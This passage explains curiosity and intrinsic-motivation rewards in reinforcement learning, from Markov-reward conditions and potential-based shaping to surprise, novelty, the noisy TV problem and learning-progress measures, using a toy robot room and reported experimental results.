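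The fifth condition is what makes a Markov reward possible. Put the same step t in front of two histories, and the gap in value between them must shrink by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends only on t. Bowling and colleagues prove that the five conditions hold if and only if some reward r and discount γ satisfy

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

for every step t and history h. The red and blue buttons violate the fifth condition. The strict preference for safety over speed violates the fourth.

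### The box is worth shaking once

We can use the robot's room to check whether exploring fits the formula. Here, the utility of a history is the number of lasting facts the robot has learned from it, so shaking the box is worth 1, setting the switch is worth 1, and watching the screen is worth 0. We then add a shake of the box to the start of each history.

- A shake and then the screen is worth 1, so r(shake) = 1.
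- A shake and then another shake is also worth 1. The formula gives 1 = 1 + γ(shake) · 1, so γ(shake) = 0.
- A shake and then the switch is worth 2. The formula gives 2 = 1 + γ(shake) · 1, so γ(shake) = 1.

The discount can't be both 0 and 1, so no Markov reward defined on the robot's observations and actions can express the goal of discovering things, even in a room with only two things to discover.

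The remedy is simple in principle. Bowling and colleagues point out that the first four conditions already guarantee a reward equal to the change in utility at each step:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

For the box, this is 1 the first time the robot shakes it and 0 every time after. The box, the arm and the sound of the bell are the same both times, and only the robot's knowledge differs. The reward therefore has to depend on the history that produced that knowledge.

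Exploring can be written down as a reward if the reward can depend on the past or the robot's knowledge counts as part of the state. In the room, counting knowledge adds only four possibilities, since the robot may or may not know the wiring and may or may not know what is in the box. With thirty such facts, there are over a billion combinations. Bowling and colleagues warn that a reward of this kind may need a complete memory of the history, which a real agent doesn't have. Practical curiosity rewards replace that memory with something easier to compute, such as a count of visits or the error of a world model, and how well they work depends heavily on how good the replacement is.

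Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) base the theory in *BAMDP Shaping* on a state that includes everything the agent has experienced. They define the value of information as the extra reward an ideal agent can expect because of what it has learned. Their example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. It can eat there for a guaranteed reward, or give up some reward to inspect a nearby bush that has a one-in-ten chance of having better food. Inspecting the bush once may be worth the lost reward, but if the bush is empty, the caterpillar should go back to the weed and stay there.

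By this definition, watching random patterns on a screen is correctly judged worthless, but so is learning about anything else in the robot's room, because the robot has no task that the knowledge could help with. A designer who still wants the robot to explore has to assume that tasks will come later or treat knowledge as valuable in itself.

### What happens to the reward over an endless life

A reward given only once for each discovery runs out. In the room, the robot can earn at most 2 points in its lifetime, and how this compares with doing nothing depends on how the designer adds up rewards.

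The long-run average reward can't distinguish a robot that earns two points in total from one that never moves and earns zero, because two points divided by an ever longer lifetime tends to zero.

Comparing running totals is a little better. Bowling and colleagues rank one policy at least as high as another if, from some step onwards, its running total is never lower. By this rule, the robot that explores beats the one that never does. But a robot that waits a million steps before touching anything ties with one that starts immediately, because their totals are equal from then on.

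Discounting breaks this tie. At γ = 0.9, learning both facts in the first two steps earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, and any delay lowers the total. But a discovery at the fiftieth step is worth only about 0.6% of what it would be worth at the first, so a small distraction along the way can outweigh it.

Rewards that don't run out cause the opposite problem. If the designer rewards the unpredictability of the next observation, the robot can keep earning reward forever by watching the screen. Some bonuses shrink with each visit but still add up to infinity. For example, a bonus of 1/√n for the nth visit to a place totals roughly 2√n after n visits, while the average per visit falls to zero. If two policies both collect this bonus forever, the designer can't rank them by total or by long-run average, because both totals are infinite and both averages are zero.

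The ties arise partly because nothing in the room ever changes. If someone rewired the lamp at random every night, there would be a new bit to learn each day, and a robot that kept checking would earn more on average than one that didn't.

### The best reward for a limited learner

Even a designer who does have a measure of success may do better by rewarding something else. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two. The designer's measure, which they call fitness, assigns a score F(h) to an agent's whole life h. The reward r is what the agent learns from. The best reward is the one whose learner ends up with the highest expected fitness:

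r* = the r that maximizes E[F(h)], where h is the life of this agent, learning from r, in an environment drawn at random.

In one experiment, a simulated bird lives for 10,000 steps on a 3 × 3 grid made of three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor. The bird can't see the worm until it reaches that square, and when it eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. Fitness is the number of worms eaten. The bird learns a model of the grid and plans with it, but the model assumes that the current observation contains everything relevant, so it can't represent which corridors the bird has just checked.

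Singh and colleagues gave the bird a weighted sum of two rewards, one for eating and one for doing something it had not recently done in the same place. They searched for the best weights and averaged the results over 200 sampled environments.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on not having done it recently | Worms eaten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fitness itself | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
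| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random. After finding a worm, its model predicted food where the last worm had been, and the bird got stuck. The second reward kept it moving systematically from corridor to corridor. The bird still needed some reward for eating, or it would have passed over worms it found.

A second experiment comes closer to exploring without a task. The agent lived for 20,000 steps in a small grid with two boxes, and there was no food for the first half of its life. After that, every closed box contained food, which the agent had to eat just after opening the box. The best of 54,000 candidate rewards penalized opening a box (−0.01) slightly less than going hungry with nothing happening (−0.05). The agent therefore played with the boxes while they were empty, and it already knew how to reach and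 open them when the food came.

These results go against a simple reading of "reward is enough", on which any sensible reward will do if the environment is rich enough. (Satinder Singh is an author of both papers.) Singh and colleagues agree that a learner could manage with only the fitness reward if it had enough time, a fixed world and a good representation of that world. They argue that the extra reward makes up for what a particular learner lacks. A bird that remembered the last two corridors it had visited would presumably need it much less. The method requires a measure of fitness and enough simulated lives to try thousands of rewards. For a robot without a task, the designer could define fitness as success at tasks that arrive later, just as the food arrived later in the second experiment.

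### Bonuses that leave the task alone

Singh and colleagues wanted a reward that permanently changes what the agent does. A designer who already has a task often wants a bonus that speeds up learning without changing which behaviour is best, but careless bonuses do change it. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, recall a soccer robot that earned points for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate. A simulated bicycle rewarded for moving towards a goal rode in small circles and never arrived, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and wasn't penalized for moving away.

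Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found the standard cure in 1999, which goes by the name of potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), such as its closeness to the goal, and pays a bonus for each move from s to s′ of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a state with a higher potential earns points, and moving back costs them. Added up over an endless life, with the usual discounting, the bonuses are

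[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The remaining term depends only on where the agent started, so all policies gain or lose the same amount and the best policy does not change.

Ordinary curiosity bonuses don't have this form. A surprise bonus rewards the robot at the screen repeatedly, and no later step subtracts that reward. The bonus also changes as the world model learns, so it isn't a fixed function of the states before and after a move, as the original proof requires. Also, if the episode stops at step N, a term γᴺΦ(s_N) is left over, and the agent can influence it by choosing where to finish.

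Forbes and colleagues extended the proof to potentials that depend on the agent's whole training history, and devised Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), a family of methods for converting existing bonuses into this form. In effect, the agent receives the bonus during the episode and has it subtracted by the end. The conversion works only for bonuses that don't depend on the agent's future actions, which excludes most rewards for control over outcomes. Lidayan and colleagues object to cancelling the bonus at the end of each episode, because what the agent learned is still useful afterwards. If a robot learns continuously rather than in episodes, there is no episode end at which to cancel the bonus.

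Their own solution is a potential that can only rise and has an upper limit, such as the number of different levers an agent has tried. Once the potential is close to its limit, the remaining bonus is too small to distract the agent much from the task. They tested this with 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. This bonus made the agent try more levers, and it still settled on the right one. With a bonus for varied behaviour, it kept switching between the right lever and others. In Mountain Car, a standard problem where a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, a bonus for being far from the bottom led the agent to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. A bonus based on the greatest distance reached so far helped it reach the goal sooner.

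The guarantee doesn't help a robot with no task. If the extrinsic reward is always zero, every policy is optimal, and a bonus that preserves the set of optimal policies leaves them all tied. Suppose the potential is the number of facts the robot knows, and γ = 0.9. Learning its first fact by shaking the box earns the robot 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. If it learns nothing else, it receives 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 at every later step. After discounting, those losses add up to −0.9, which cancels the gain from looking. A reward that makes exploring worthwhile on its own therefore has to break the rule that keeps shaping from changing which policies are optimal.

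### What bonuses did to behaviour in small mazes

Few researchers have measured how much curiosity bonuses distort behaviour in practice. Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025), in *Minding Motivation*, trained agents on five grid mazes that give extrinsic reward only at the goal, with more for a quicker route. They compared an agent with no bonus to agents given a bonus for rarely seen states, random behaviour or prediction error. They tested each bonus with and without GRM, and ran every combination ten times.

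The bonuses often helped the agent find the goal. In a small maze with a key and a locked door, the agent without a bonus failed in two of ten runs and averaged a score of about 0.78, while the best agents reached about 0.95. But in a maze of four rooms, most bonuses lowered the score, apparently because the agents spent too long looking around inside rooms.

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues measured changes in behaviour by comparing how often trained agents stood on each square with how often the agent without a bonus did. On their scale, 0 means identical patterns and 2 means no overlap. In each cell below, the first number is for the plain bonus and the second is for the same bonus with GRM.

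| Bonus | Key and door | Empty room | Four rooms | Two doors in order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rarely seen states | 0.40 / 0.37 | 0.42 / 0.79 | 0.62 / 0.72 | 0.50 / 0.61 |
| Random behaviour | 0.43 / 0.48 | 0.77 / 0.78 | 0.84 / 0.67 | 0.99 / 0.55 |
| Prediction error | 0.31 / 0.49 | 0.27 / 0.32 | 0.76 / 0.74 | 0.77 / 0.63 |

GRM brought behaviour closer to that of the agent without a bonus in only five of the twelve comparisons. This doesn't contradict the proof, which concerns the best possible policy rather than the one an agent has reached when training stops. The agent without a bonus was often not optimal either. In the empty room it sometimes made unnecessary turns, while the agent with GRM and the bonus for random behaviour learned the most efficient route, so the latter's score of 0.78 reflects an improvement.

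In the fifth maze, a larger version of the one with the key and the door, the agent never learned the task without a bonus. With the bonus for rarely seen states, it solved the task in four of ten runs, and with GRM as well, in six of ten. With so few runs, that difference could easily be chance.

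## Surprise, novelty and learning progress

In the small room, a count of the facts the robot has learned gives the right reward, but nobody can list in advance the facts about a real house. Designers therefore need a number that the robot can compute from its observations and its own models, and that is high when the robot is learning. The oldest proposal is surprise, which rewards the robot for observations to which its world model gave a low probability:

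reward = −log₂ P(next observation | past observations, action)

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) credits the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber with the idea, proposed in 1991, of rewarding an agent in proportion to its world model's prediction error. For camera images, designers usually measure this error as the squared distance between the predicted and actual images. Up to constants, this equals the negative log-probability of the actual image if the model assumes its errors are normally distributed with a fixed variance.

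In the room with the lamp, the screen and the box, the robot earns 2 bits each time it looks at the screen, but only 1 bit the first time it uses the switch and 1 bit the first time it shakes the box. Over a hundred steps, it earns 200 bits if it only looks at the screen, and 198 bits if it spends two of those steps learning about the lamp and the box. The policy with the highest reward therefore never touches the switch or the box.

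A better world model doesn't stop an agent rewarded for surprise from seeking out what it can't predict. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) points out that with a perfect model the expected reward equals the entropy of the next observation, so the agent goes wherever entropy is highest. A weak model, or a camera that misses part of the scene, can cause the same problem even in a world with no randomness.

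### Predicting only what the agent can affect

In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues tried to reward surprise without letting it distract the agent. In their example, no model can predict where each leaf of a tree in a breeze will be in the next image, so an agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels would watch the tree forever. They wanted the agent to predict what it controls and what can affect it, such as another driver's car, and to ignore the leaves.

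Their system, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, computes the reward in four steps:

1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the images before and after an action into two short lists of numbers, the features φ(s) and φ(s′).
2. An inverse model guesses the action a from φ(s) and φ(s′). Training improves the guess by adjusting both the inverse model and the encoder.
3. A forward model predicts φ(s′) from φ(s) and a.
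4. The reward is the forward model's error, (η/2) · ‖predicted φ(s′) − φ(s′)‖², where η sets the scale.

The leaves' positions don't help the inverse model predict whether the agent turned left or right, so training doesn't push the encoder to keep them. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026), which reuses the idea to train world models, notes that the encoder in Pathak and colleagues' system learns only from the inverse model's errors. An encoder trained only on the forward model's errors could make prediction trivial by giving every image the same features.

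This works for the screen in the robot's room. Any of the four patterns is enough for the inverse model to predict that the robot went to the screen, and it doesn't matter which one appears. The encoder can therefore give all four the same features, and the reward for watching falls to zero. Light and dark do matter, because they show which way the robot set the switch.

Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a nine-room maze from the game Doom that gave a reward only for finding a vest. An agent without curiosity never found the vest when it started 270 steps away by the best route, while the curious agent always found it eventually. From 350 steps away, the curious agent succeeded in 66% of runs, and an agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels never did. They then filled 40% of the image with white noise. From the nearer start, the curious agent still succeeded every time, while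 the pixel-predicting agent did much worse than before.

An agent playing Super Mario Bros. with curiosity as its only reward got through about 30% of the first level. It stopped near a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. In another level, an agent that had already learned everything up to a hard obstacle earned almost no reward. Its policy got worse with further training, and its average distance fell from 319 to 98.

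Even without noise, the method's features can miss important parts of the world that the agent cannot immediately affect, as Burda and colleagues warn. The encoder keeps what helps the inverse model identify the agent's last action, so it may leave out another driver's car.

### The noisy TV

Despite these problems, surprise often works well in games. Burda and colleagues trained agents on 54 simulated environments with no extrinsic reward and no signal that a game had ended. Agents using the features from Pathak and colleagues' method scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, the player knocks out bricks with a ball. Losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the agent can already predict, so the agent learned to stay alive. When both players in the table-tennis game Pong were trained this way, their rallies grew so long that the game program broke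 down.

Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers lay out levels so that new sights and progress go together. Houses are not designed this way, and the games also contain little randomness. To show what randomness does, they used a maze with nine rooms and a reward in the farthest one. Agents trained on that reward alone never found it, but agents that were also rewarded for curiosity usually learned to find it every time. The researchers then tested an old thought experiment, the noisy TV, by putting a television in the maze and giving the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. Learning became drastically slower, although some agents still reached the goal consistently after a long time.

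With the extra action, the inverse model no longer filters out the screen's random patterns. Suppose the screen in the robot's room changes only when the robot presses a button. A change of pattern is then evidence that the robot pressed the button, so the encoder must tell the patterns apart. The forward model still can't predict which pattern comes next, so the robot can keep earning rewards indefinitely by pressing the button. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes this as a known weakness of the inverse-model approach.

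Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, measured how much random noise can reduce a curiosity-driven agent's exploration. In the Mountain Car problem, an agent whose curiosity reward used inverse-model features reached 90.9% of the possible combinations of position and speed. When they added an action that froze the car and replaced its sensor readings with random numbers, the agent reached only 12.8%.

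An agent can also get stuck on randomness in its own actions, with no television in the environment. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game of connected rooms where points are rare. To stop agents from memorizing a fixed sequence of moves, the game sometimes repeated the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. An agent rewarded for prediction error ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the doorway it could not predict whether its next step would take it through, so every attempt brought more reward. It scored 400 points on average, while an agent with no curiosity reward scored 2,497. A robot with slipping wheels could get stuck in a doorway for the same reason.

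### Novelty

A designer can also reward rare observations instead of unpredictable ones. If n(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s, common choices are

reward = 1/n(s) or reward = 1/√n(s).

The effect of this bonus in the room depends on what the designer counts. If the robot counts visits to the three objects, it divides its time equally among them and spends a third of it at the screen. If it counts observations, there are eight when the box holds a bell: light, dark, ringing, silence and the four patterns. Under the square-root bonus, the most rewarding policy sees all eight about equally often, so the robot spends half its time at the screen. Either way, it sets the switch and shakes the box early on, which is already better than what it does when rewarded for surprise. But a real television almost never shows the same image twice, so nearly every image has a count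 of one and earns the full bonus.

Counting also fails for ordinary cameras, because even a familiar kitchen never looks exactly the same twice. "Pseudo-counts" deal with this by estimating how often the agent has seen similar images. Random network distillation, the method that Burda and colleagues introduced in their Montezuma paper, avoids counting altogether. It uses two neural networks. The target network f starts with random weights and never changes, so it turns each image x into an arbitrary but fixed list of numbers. The predictor network f̂ learns to reproduce those numbers for the images the agent sees. The reward is the remaining error:

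reward = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The predictor's error is large for unfamiliar images and shrinks as it trains on more images like them. Burda and colleagues checked this with handwritten digits by training the predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. The more examples of the other digit it had seen, the smaller its error on new images of that digit.

The advantage over ordinary surprise is that randomness in the world does not leave a permanent error. A world model has to predict the next image, which may be random, but this predictor already has the image and only has to reproduce a fixed calculation on it. In the robot's room, it eventually learns all four patterns, and the screen stops producing reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, the method averaged 8,152 points, against 4,753 for an average human player. One agent whose reward excluded the game's points found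 21 of the first level's 24 rooms.

It still rewards unfamiliar sights, even when the agent learns nothing from them. After seeing the lamp light up in one switch position, the robot knows that the other position turns it off, but it still earns a bonus for seeing the lamp dark. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents that had collected all the points they could reliably get jumped back and forth over a moving skull, perhaps because dangerous situations remained rare in their experience. They also rarely saved the keys they needed for two doors at the end of the level, because opening nearer doors brought an immediate reward.

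White noise also remains a problem, because each noisy image is new. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) makes the bonus more consistent by drawing the target numbers from a normal distribution. This makes it possible to analyze how the bonus shrinks, but the analysis assumes that the targets for different states are independent, which may not be true of similar states.

### The dark room

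Penalizing surprise instead of rewarding it sends the agent from the television back to the blank wall, or to whatever else is most predictable. In the robot's room, the most predictable thing is a box left still, which is always silent. The usual example of this problem is an agent that enters a dark, silent room and never leaves.

An agent that minimizes surprise could stay in a dark room, where little happens. This example is an objection to the free-energy principle, a theory of the brain by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, which holds that living things act to minimize surprise. Defenders of the principle reply that surprise depends on what the agent expects, and that evolution has given animals built-in expectations of food, warmth and company. An animal that expects to be fed would therefore find it very surprising to grow hungry in the dark.

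Kim, Kanazawa and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Goal-Directed Behaviors via Active Inference with Self-Prior*, give the mathematical version. Such an agent chooses actions that minimize its expected free energy, roughly

G = −E[log p̃(o)] − E[KL(q(s|o) ‖ q(s))] − (entropy of the actions).

Here p̃(o) is the probability of observation o under the agent's built-in preferences. The KL term measures how much the agent expects an observation to change its beliefs q about the hidden state s of the world. The last term favours varied actions.

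Under this reply, the animal leaves the dark room only because it has been given preferences. A designer who chooses p̃ has in effect chosen an extrinsic reward, log p̃(o). If a robot has no task and p̃ is the same for every observation, only the other two terms can make it explore. The KL term also depends on what the designer includes in the hidden state s. If s contains only the wiring and the contents of the box, the robot expects to learn 1 bit from each and nothing from the screen. If s also includes the pattern now on the screen, each look at the screen removes 2 bits of uncertainty, so the noisy TV problem returns.

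Kim and colleagues wanted the preferences to come from experience. Their agent learns a "self-prior", a model of how its body usually feels and looks, and uses it as part of p̃. In the experiment, a simulated infant first gathered experience without a sticker on its arm. When a sticker appeared on the left arm, the sensations no longer matched the self-prior, and the infant reached for the sticker with its right hand without ever having received a reward for reaching.

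This plausibly explains one kind of infant behaviour, in which a child reaches for something that feels odd. It doesn't explain why a toddler goes looking for a cupboard she has never opened. Kim and colleagues place the self-prior among motives driven by familiarity. A robot with only that motive would prefer whatever it had sensed most often.

### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

Surprise does not distinguish uncertainty about the lamp's wiring from uncertainty about the screen's next pattern. Researchers call the first kind epistemic, because more data can remove it, and the second aleatoric, because it remains however much data the agent collects.

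Information gain rewards only the reducible part. Let w stand for the unknown facts about how the world works. The expected information gain from an action a is

I(o; w | a) = H(o | a) − H(o | w, a)

H(o | a) is the robot's uncertainty about the observation before it acts. H(o | w, a) is the uncertainty it would still have if it knew all the facts. The difference is 2 − 2 = 0 for the screen, 1 − 0 = 1 for the first use of the switch, and also 1 for the first shake of the box.

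Both kinds of uncertainty are often present at once. Suppose the bell, if there is one, is loose and rings on only half of the shakes. The first shake then has a one in four chance of ringing, which is 0.81 bits of uncertainty. Of this, 0.5 bits would remain even if the robot knew what was in the box, so the expected information gain is 0.31 bits. Once the robot hears the bell, it knows what is in the box, so further shakes provide no information gain. A reward for surprise would still average 1 bit per shake.

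Learning progress estimates something similar from the world model's errors. Schmidhuber's second proposal of 1991, as Bhaskara and Wang write it, is

reward = error before an update − error after the update

with both errors measured on the same observation. For an ideal learner in the room, the error on the screen is 2 bits before and 2 bits after, so the reward is 0. The error on the lamp falls from 1 bit to 0, which earns 1.

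| Reward | Each look at the screen | First use of the switch, first shake | Later uses and shakes | Best plan over 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surprise | 2 bits | 1 bit each | 0 | Watch the screen throughout |
| Visits to each object, 1/√n | Falls slowly | 1 each | Falls slowly | Divide time equally |
| Penalty for surprise | −2 bits | −1 bit each | 0 | Leave the box still |
| Information gain or learning progress | 0 | 1 bit each | 0 | Learn both facts, after which nothing earns a reward |

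Information gain and learning progress pass this test, but a real robot can compute neither exactly. Computing information gain exactly would require tracking the probability of every possible set of facts. Measuring learning progress requires knowing how well an earlier version of the model would have done. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues wrote that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. Most research since then has been about finding good approximations.

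### Disagreement between models

One way to estimate reducible uncertainty is to train several world models and measure how much their predictions differ. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) uses the variance of these predictions as the reward. The models start with different random weights, so their predictions differ in situations they haven't been trained on. With enough data the predictions converge, even for noise, because each model learns to predict the average outcome. In the room, some models will at first predict light for a given switch position and others dark, but after one try they should all predict the same result. For the screen, all the models eventually assign each pattern a probability of one in four.

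Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, combined this with planning. Their agent, Plan2Explore, trains five small models to predict the features of the next image. With predictions μ₁ to μ₅ and their average μ̄, the reward is

D = ¼ · Σ (μₖ − μ̄)²

D approximates information gain if every model assumes the same fixed amount of noise. It captures what the agent can learn about the average outcome, but not about how much outcomes vary.

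Planning matters because most curiosity rewards come only after the agent has made the discovery. A robot rewarded for shaking the box learns to shake it again, when there is nothing left to find out. Plan2Explore uses its world model to simulate sequences of actions, computes how much its predictions disagree along each, and trains its policy to seek that disagreement. This lets it head for places it has never visited.

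Sekar and colleagues tested Plan2Explore on 20 tasks with simulated bodies and camera images. The agent first explored without a task. It was then given a reward function and learned the task inside its world model, without acting further. It did almost as well as Dreamer, which had received the task reward throughout, and better at making a one-legged hopper hop. The comparison on a simulated cheetah is more relevant to exploring without a task. A Dreamer agent trained to run forwards could not apply what it had learned to running backwards or flipping, while Plan2Explore learned all of these movements from the same exploration. The tasks did not include a noisy TV.

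Robotics researchers now use similar signals to decide what data to collect. In *Learning to See through Action* (2026), a world model's curiosity signal helps direct a robot towards experiences that will improve its vision model.

Plan2Explore does make one mistake that the room brings out clearly. It scores each imagined step separately, so a plan to shake the box twice appears to be worth 1 + 1 = 2 bits, as much as a plan to shake the box and set the switch. But the second shake would teach it nothing. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, correct this with conditional information gain, which starts from an exact rule for adding up information:

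I(w; s₁, …, s_T | D) = Σₜ I(w; sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, D)

Here D is all the data collected so far, and s₁ to s_T are the steps of an imagined plan. Each step counts only for the information it would add to the past data and the earlier steps. Two shakes are then worth 1 + 0 = 1 bit, and a shake followed by the switch is worth 2 bits.

Joseph and colleagues can't compute this exactly for neural networks, so they also use five models. Their reward at each step is

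log(disagreement at this step + noise level − disagreement already explained by earlier steps)

At each step, every model's prediction differs from the average in some direction. A step counts as "already explained" if the pattern of these differences resembles the pattern at an earlier step. The two steps then probably concern the same unknown fact, and the later one loses most of its reward.

Joseph and colleagues compared the method with six others on twelve tasks, in five runs each. The tasks included mazes with keys and doors, a four-legged robot in a maze and a robot moving cubes, and five of the twelve had a noisy TV triggered by the agent's actions. In the three small grid mazes with a noisy TV, only conditional information gain and Plan2Explore kept solving the task at a meaningful rate. The success rates of random network distillation, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and the others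 fell to almost zero. In a clean maze of connected rooms, conditional information gain reached the goal about ten times as often as Plan2Explore. But in another clean maze, a method that seeks varied states succeeded about twice as often as conditional information gain, and in a noisy puzzle a rival method did better for reasons the researchers could not explain. The imagined plans were only about 15 steps long, and the computation needed for the correction grows with the cube of their length.

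### Measuring progress

The best-known early robot to use learning progress was a Sony robot dog. In 2007 Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner put it on a baby's play mat with a toy it could bite, a toy it could swat, and a second robot that answered its sounds. The program divided combinations of situation and action into regions, recorded the dog's prediction errors in each, and favoured regions where the average error was falling fastest. The dog's behaviour developed in an order that nobody had programmed. It began with undirected movements, moved on to biting and swatting the toys that responded, and usually started vocalising to the other robot later.

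The experiment showed that learning progress can produce something like a sequence of developmental stages, but only in an agent with a few movements and simple sensors. Oudeyer's later review, *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), suggests that in living things, novelty, surprise or prediction error may also guide attention over very short periods.

Hou and colleagues adapted learning progress to camera images in a method called Learning Progress Monitoring. It uses two networks. A dynamics model predicts the next observation, and an error model predicts how large the error would have been before the dynamics model's latest update. The method works as follows:

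1. The agent acts, and the program computes the logarithm of the dynamics model's mean squared error on the new observation.
2. The error model estimates the same quantity for the previous version of the dynamics model.
3. The reward is the estimated old error minus the actual new error.
4. After a fixed number of steps, the program trains both networks again on stored data.

If the agent watches noise, the old and new errors are about equal and the average reward is close to zero. With the error model, the program doesn't need to keep and rerun an old copy of the dynamics model. The error model also averages over many observations, which matters because the error on a single noisy image can go up even when the dynamics model has improved.

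Hou and colleagues prove that the reward is at least the information gain divided by a positive constant, and that one is zero exactly when the other is. The proof assumes independent, bell-shaped noise of equal size everywhere. It also uses the logarithm of a model's error in place of the usual measure of how well the model fits the data, and assumes that models with the same error fit equally well. The proof that the reward is zero only when the information gain is zero also requires that models with different errors fit differently. The inequality only sets a minimum for the reward, so an observation with little information could still earn a large one. It therefore doesn't guarantee that the reward ranks observations by information gain, although Hou and colleagues call the reward a monotone indicator of it.

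The experimental results are encouraging where there is noise. In a three-room maze with 2,176 possible states, Learning Progress Monitoring visited 1,434 of them when one wall showed random pixels, and 1,340 when standing still replaced the camera image with a random photograph. It did better than all of its rivals in both cases. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from remembered states came out slightly ahead, with 1,276. In Mountain Car, the researchers divided position and speed into 100 cells and measured how many each agent reached, averaged over five runs:

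| Reward | Cells reached without noise | Cells reached with noise triggered by an action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement between models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Distance from remembered states | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Metric-based novelty bonus | 89.2% | 32.5% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
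| Prediction error on inverse-model features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Without noise, four of the six other methods explored more than Learning Progress Monitoring. With noise, it explored the most, but its results varied so much between runs that its lead over disagreement could be chance. The method that subtracts estimated noise comes from *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs*. Like Learning Progress Monitoring, it tries to separate reducible from irreducible error, so its poor result shows how much performance depends on the estimate.

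### Learning what will remain unpredictable

Bhaskara and Wang start from a different weakness. Schmidhuber's learning progress looks only at the latest observation, so an agent can earn a reward for improving there while its world model gets worse at everything it learned before. They therefore begin with the improvement summed over every observation so far. Suppose the agent makes an observation at step t and training ends at step T. Without discounting, the improvements on that observation add up to

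(error at t − error at t+1) + (error at t+1 − error at t+2) + … = error at t − error at the end of training

The intermediate errors cancel, leaving only the world model's current error and the error that will remain when training is over. That final error is unknown, so a second network, the critic, learns to predict it. After each update of the world model, the critic trains on the model's new error for that observation. The reward is the current error minus the critic's prediction.

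The two proposals of 1991 differ in how they estimate the remaining error. Using surprise as the reward amounts to assuming that this error is zero, as it would be in a world without noise. One-step learning progress uses the error just after the update. This is a poor estimate, partly because it is a single sample and partly because the update pulls the model towards the same observation that the program then tests it on. The program can therefore measure a little progress even on pure noise.

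Bhaskara and Wang tested the rewards on a grid of 30 × 30 cells. Each of the 450 cells on the left has its own fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each of the 450 on the right shows a new random pattern on every visit. The agent starts on the right, next to the border, and moves one cell at a time. After 35,000 steps, the researchers measured the world model's average error on the left half. Predicting grey for every pixel would give an error of 7.07.

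| Reward | Error on learnable cells, average of five runs |
| --- | --- |
| Surprise | 7.11 |
| Random network distillation on the patterns | 6.84 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Random network distillation on the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Critic with a separate entry for each cell | 1.91 |
| Critic as a neural network | 1.86 |
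| Critic given the true noise level | 1.74 |

The agent rewarded for surprise learned nothing about the learnable left half, because it spent almost all its time in the noise. The agent rewarded for one-step learning progress avoided getting stuck in the noise but still did worse than one moving at random. The two versions of random network distillation performed differently because of their inputs, since positions repeat and noise patterns do not. With the neural critic, the agent spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, compared with 43% for random movement and 95% for the agent given the true noise level.

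This is good evidence that the formula for progress matters less than the quality of the error estimate. The critic can learn that a cell is unpredictable long before the world model has learned the predictable ones. Its estimate for the noisy cells came within 5% of the true value after about 400 steps. But the experiment used a single toy world with no obstacles, where random movement is unusually effective. Bhaskara and Wang did not include disagreement between models, and they have yet to test the critic on camera images.

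### What progress measures still get wrong

Every practical measure of learning progress compares the current error with an estimate of a past or future error. If a robot has never opened a particular cupboard, it has no record of past errors for it, so it has to base the estimate on things that look similar. In a new house, that estimate can easily be wrong.

Noisy observations also slow the estimates. Suppose a robot's errors vary by about 1 unit from one try to the next, and practice has lowered their average by 0.1. To detect this drop reliably by comparing averages, the robot needs roughly 800 tries before the practice and 800 after. Averaging over fewer tries detects changes sooner, but chance variation can then look like progress. In the grid experiment, the world model's error fell below 3.0 after 13,400 steps with the neural critic, compared with 34,400 with one-step learning progress.

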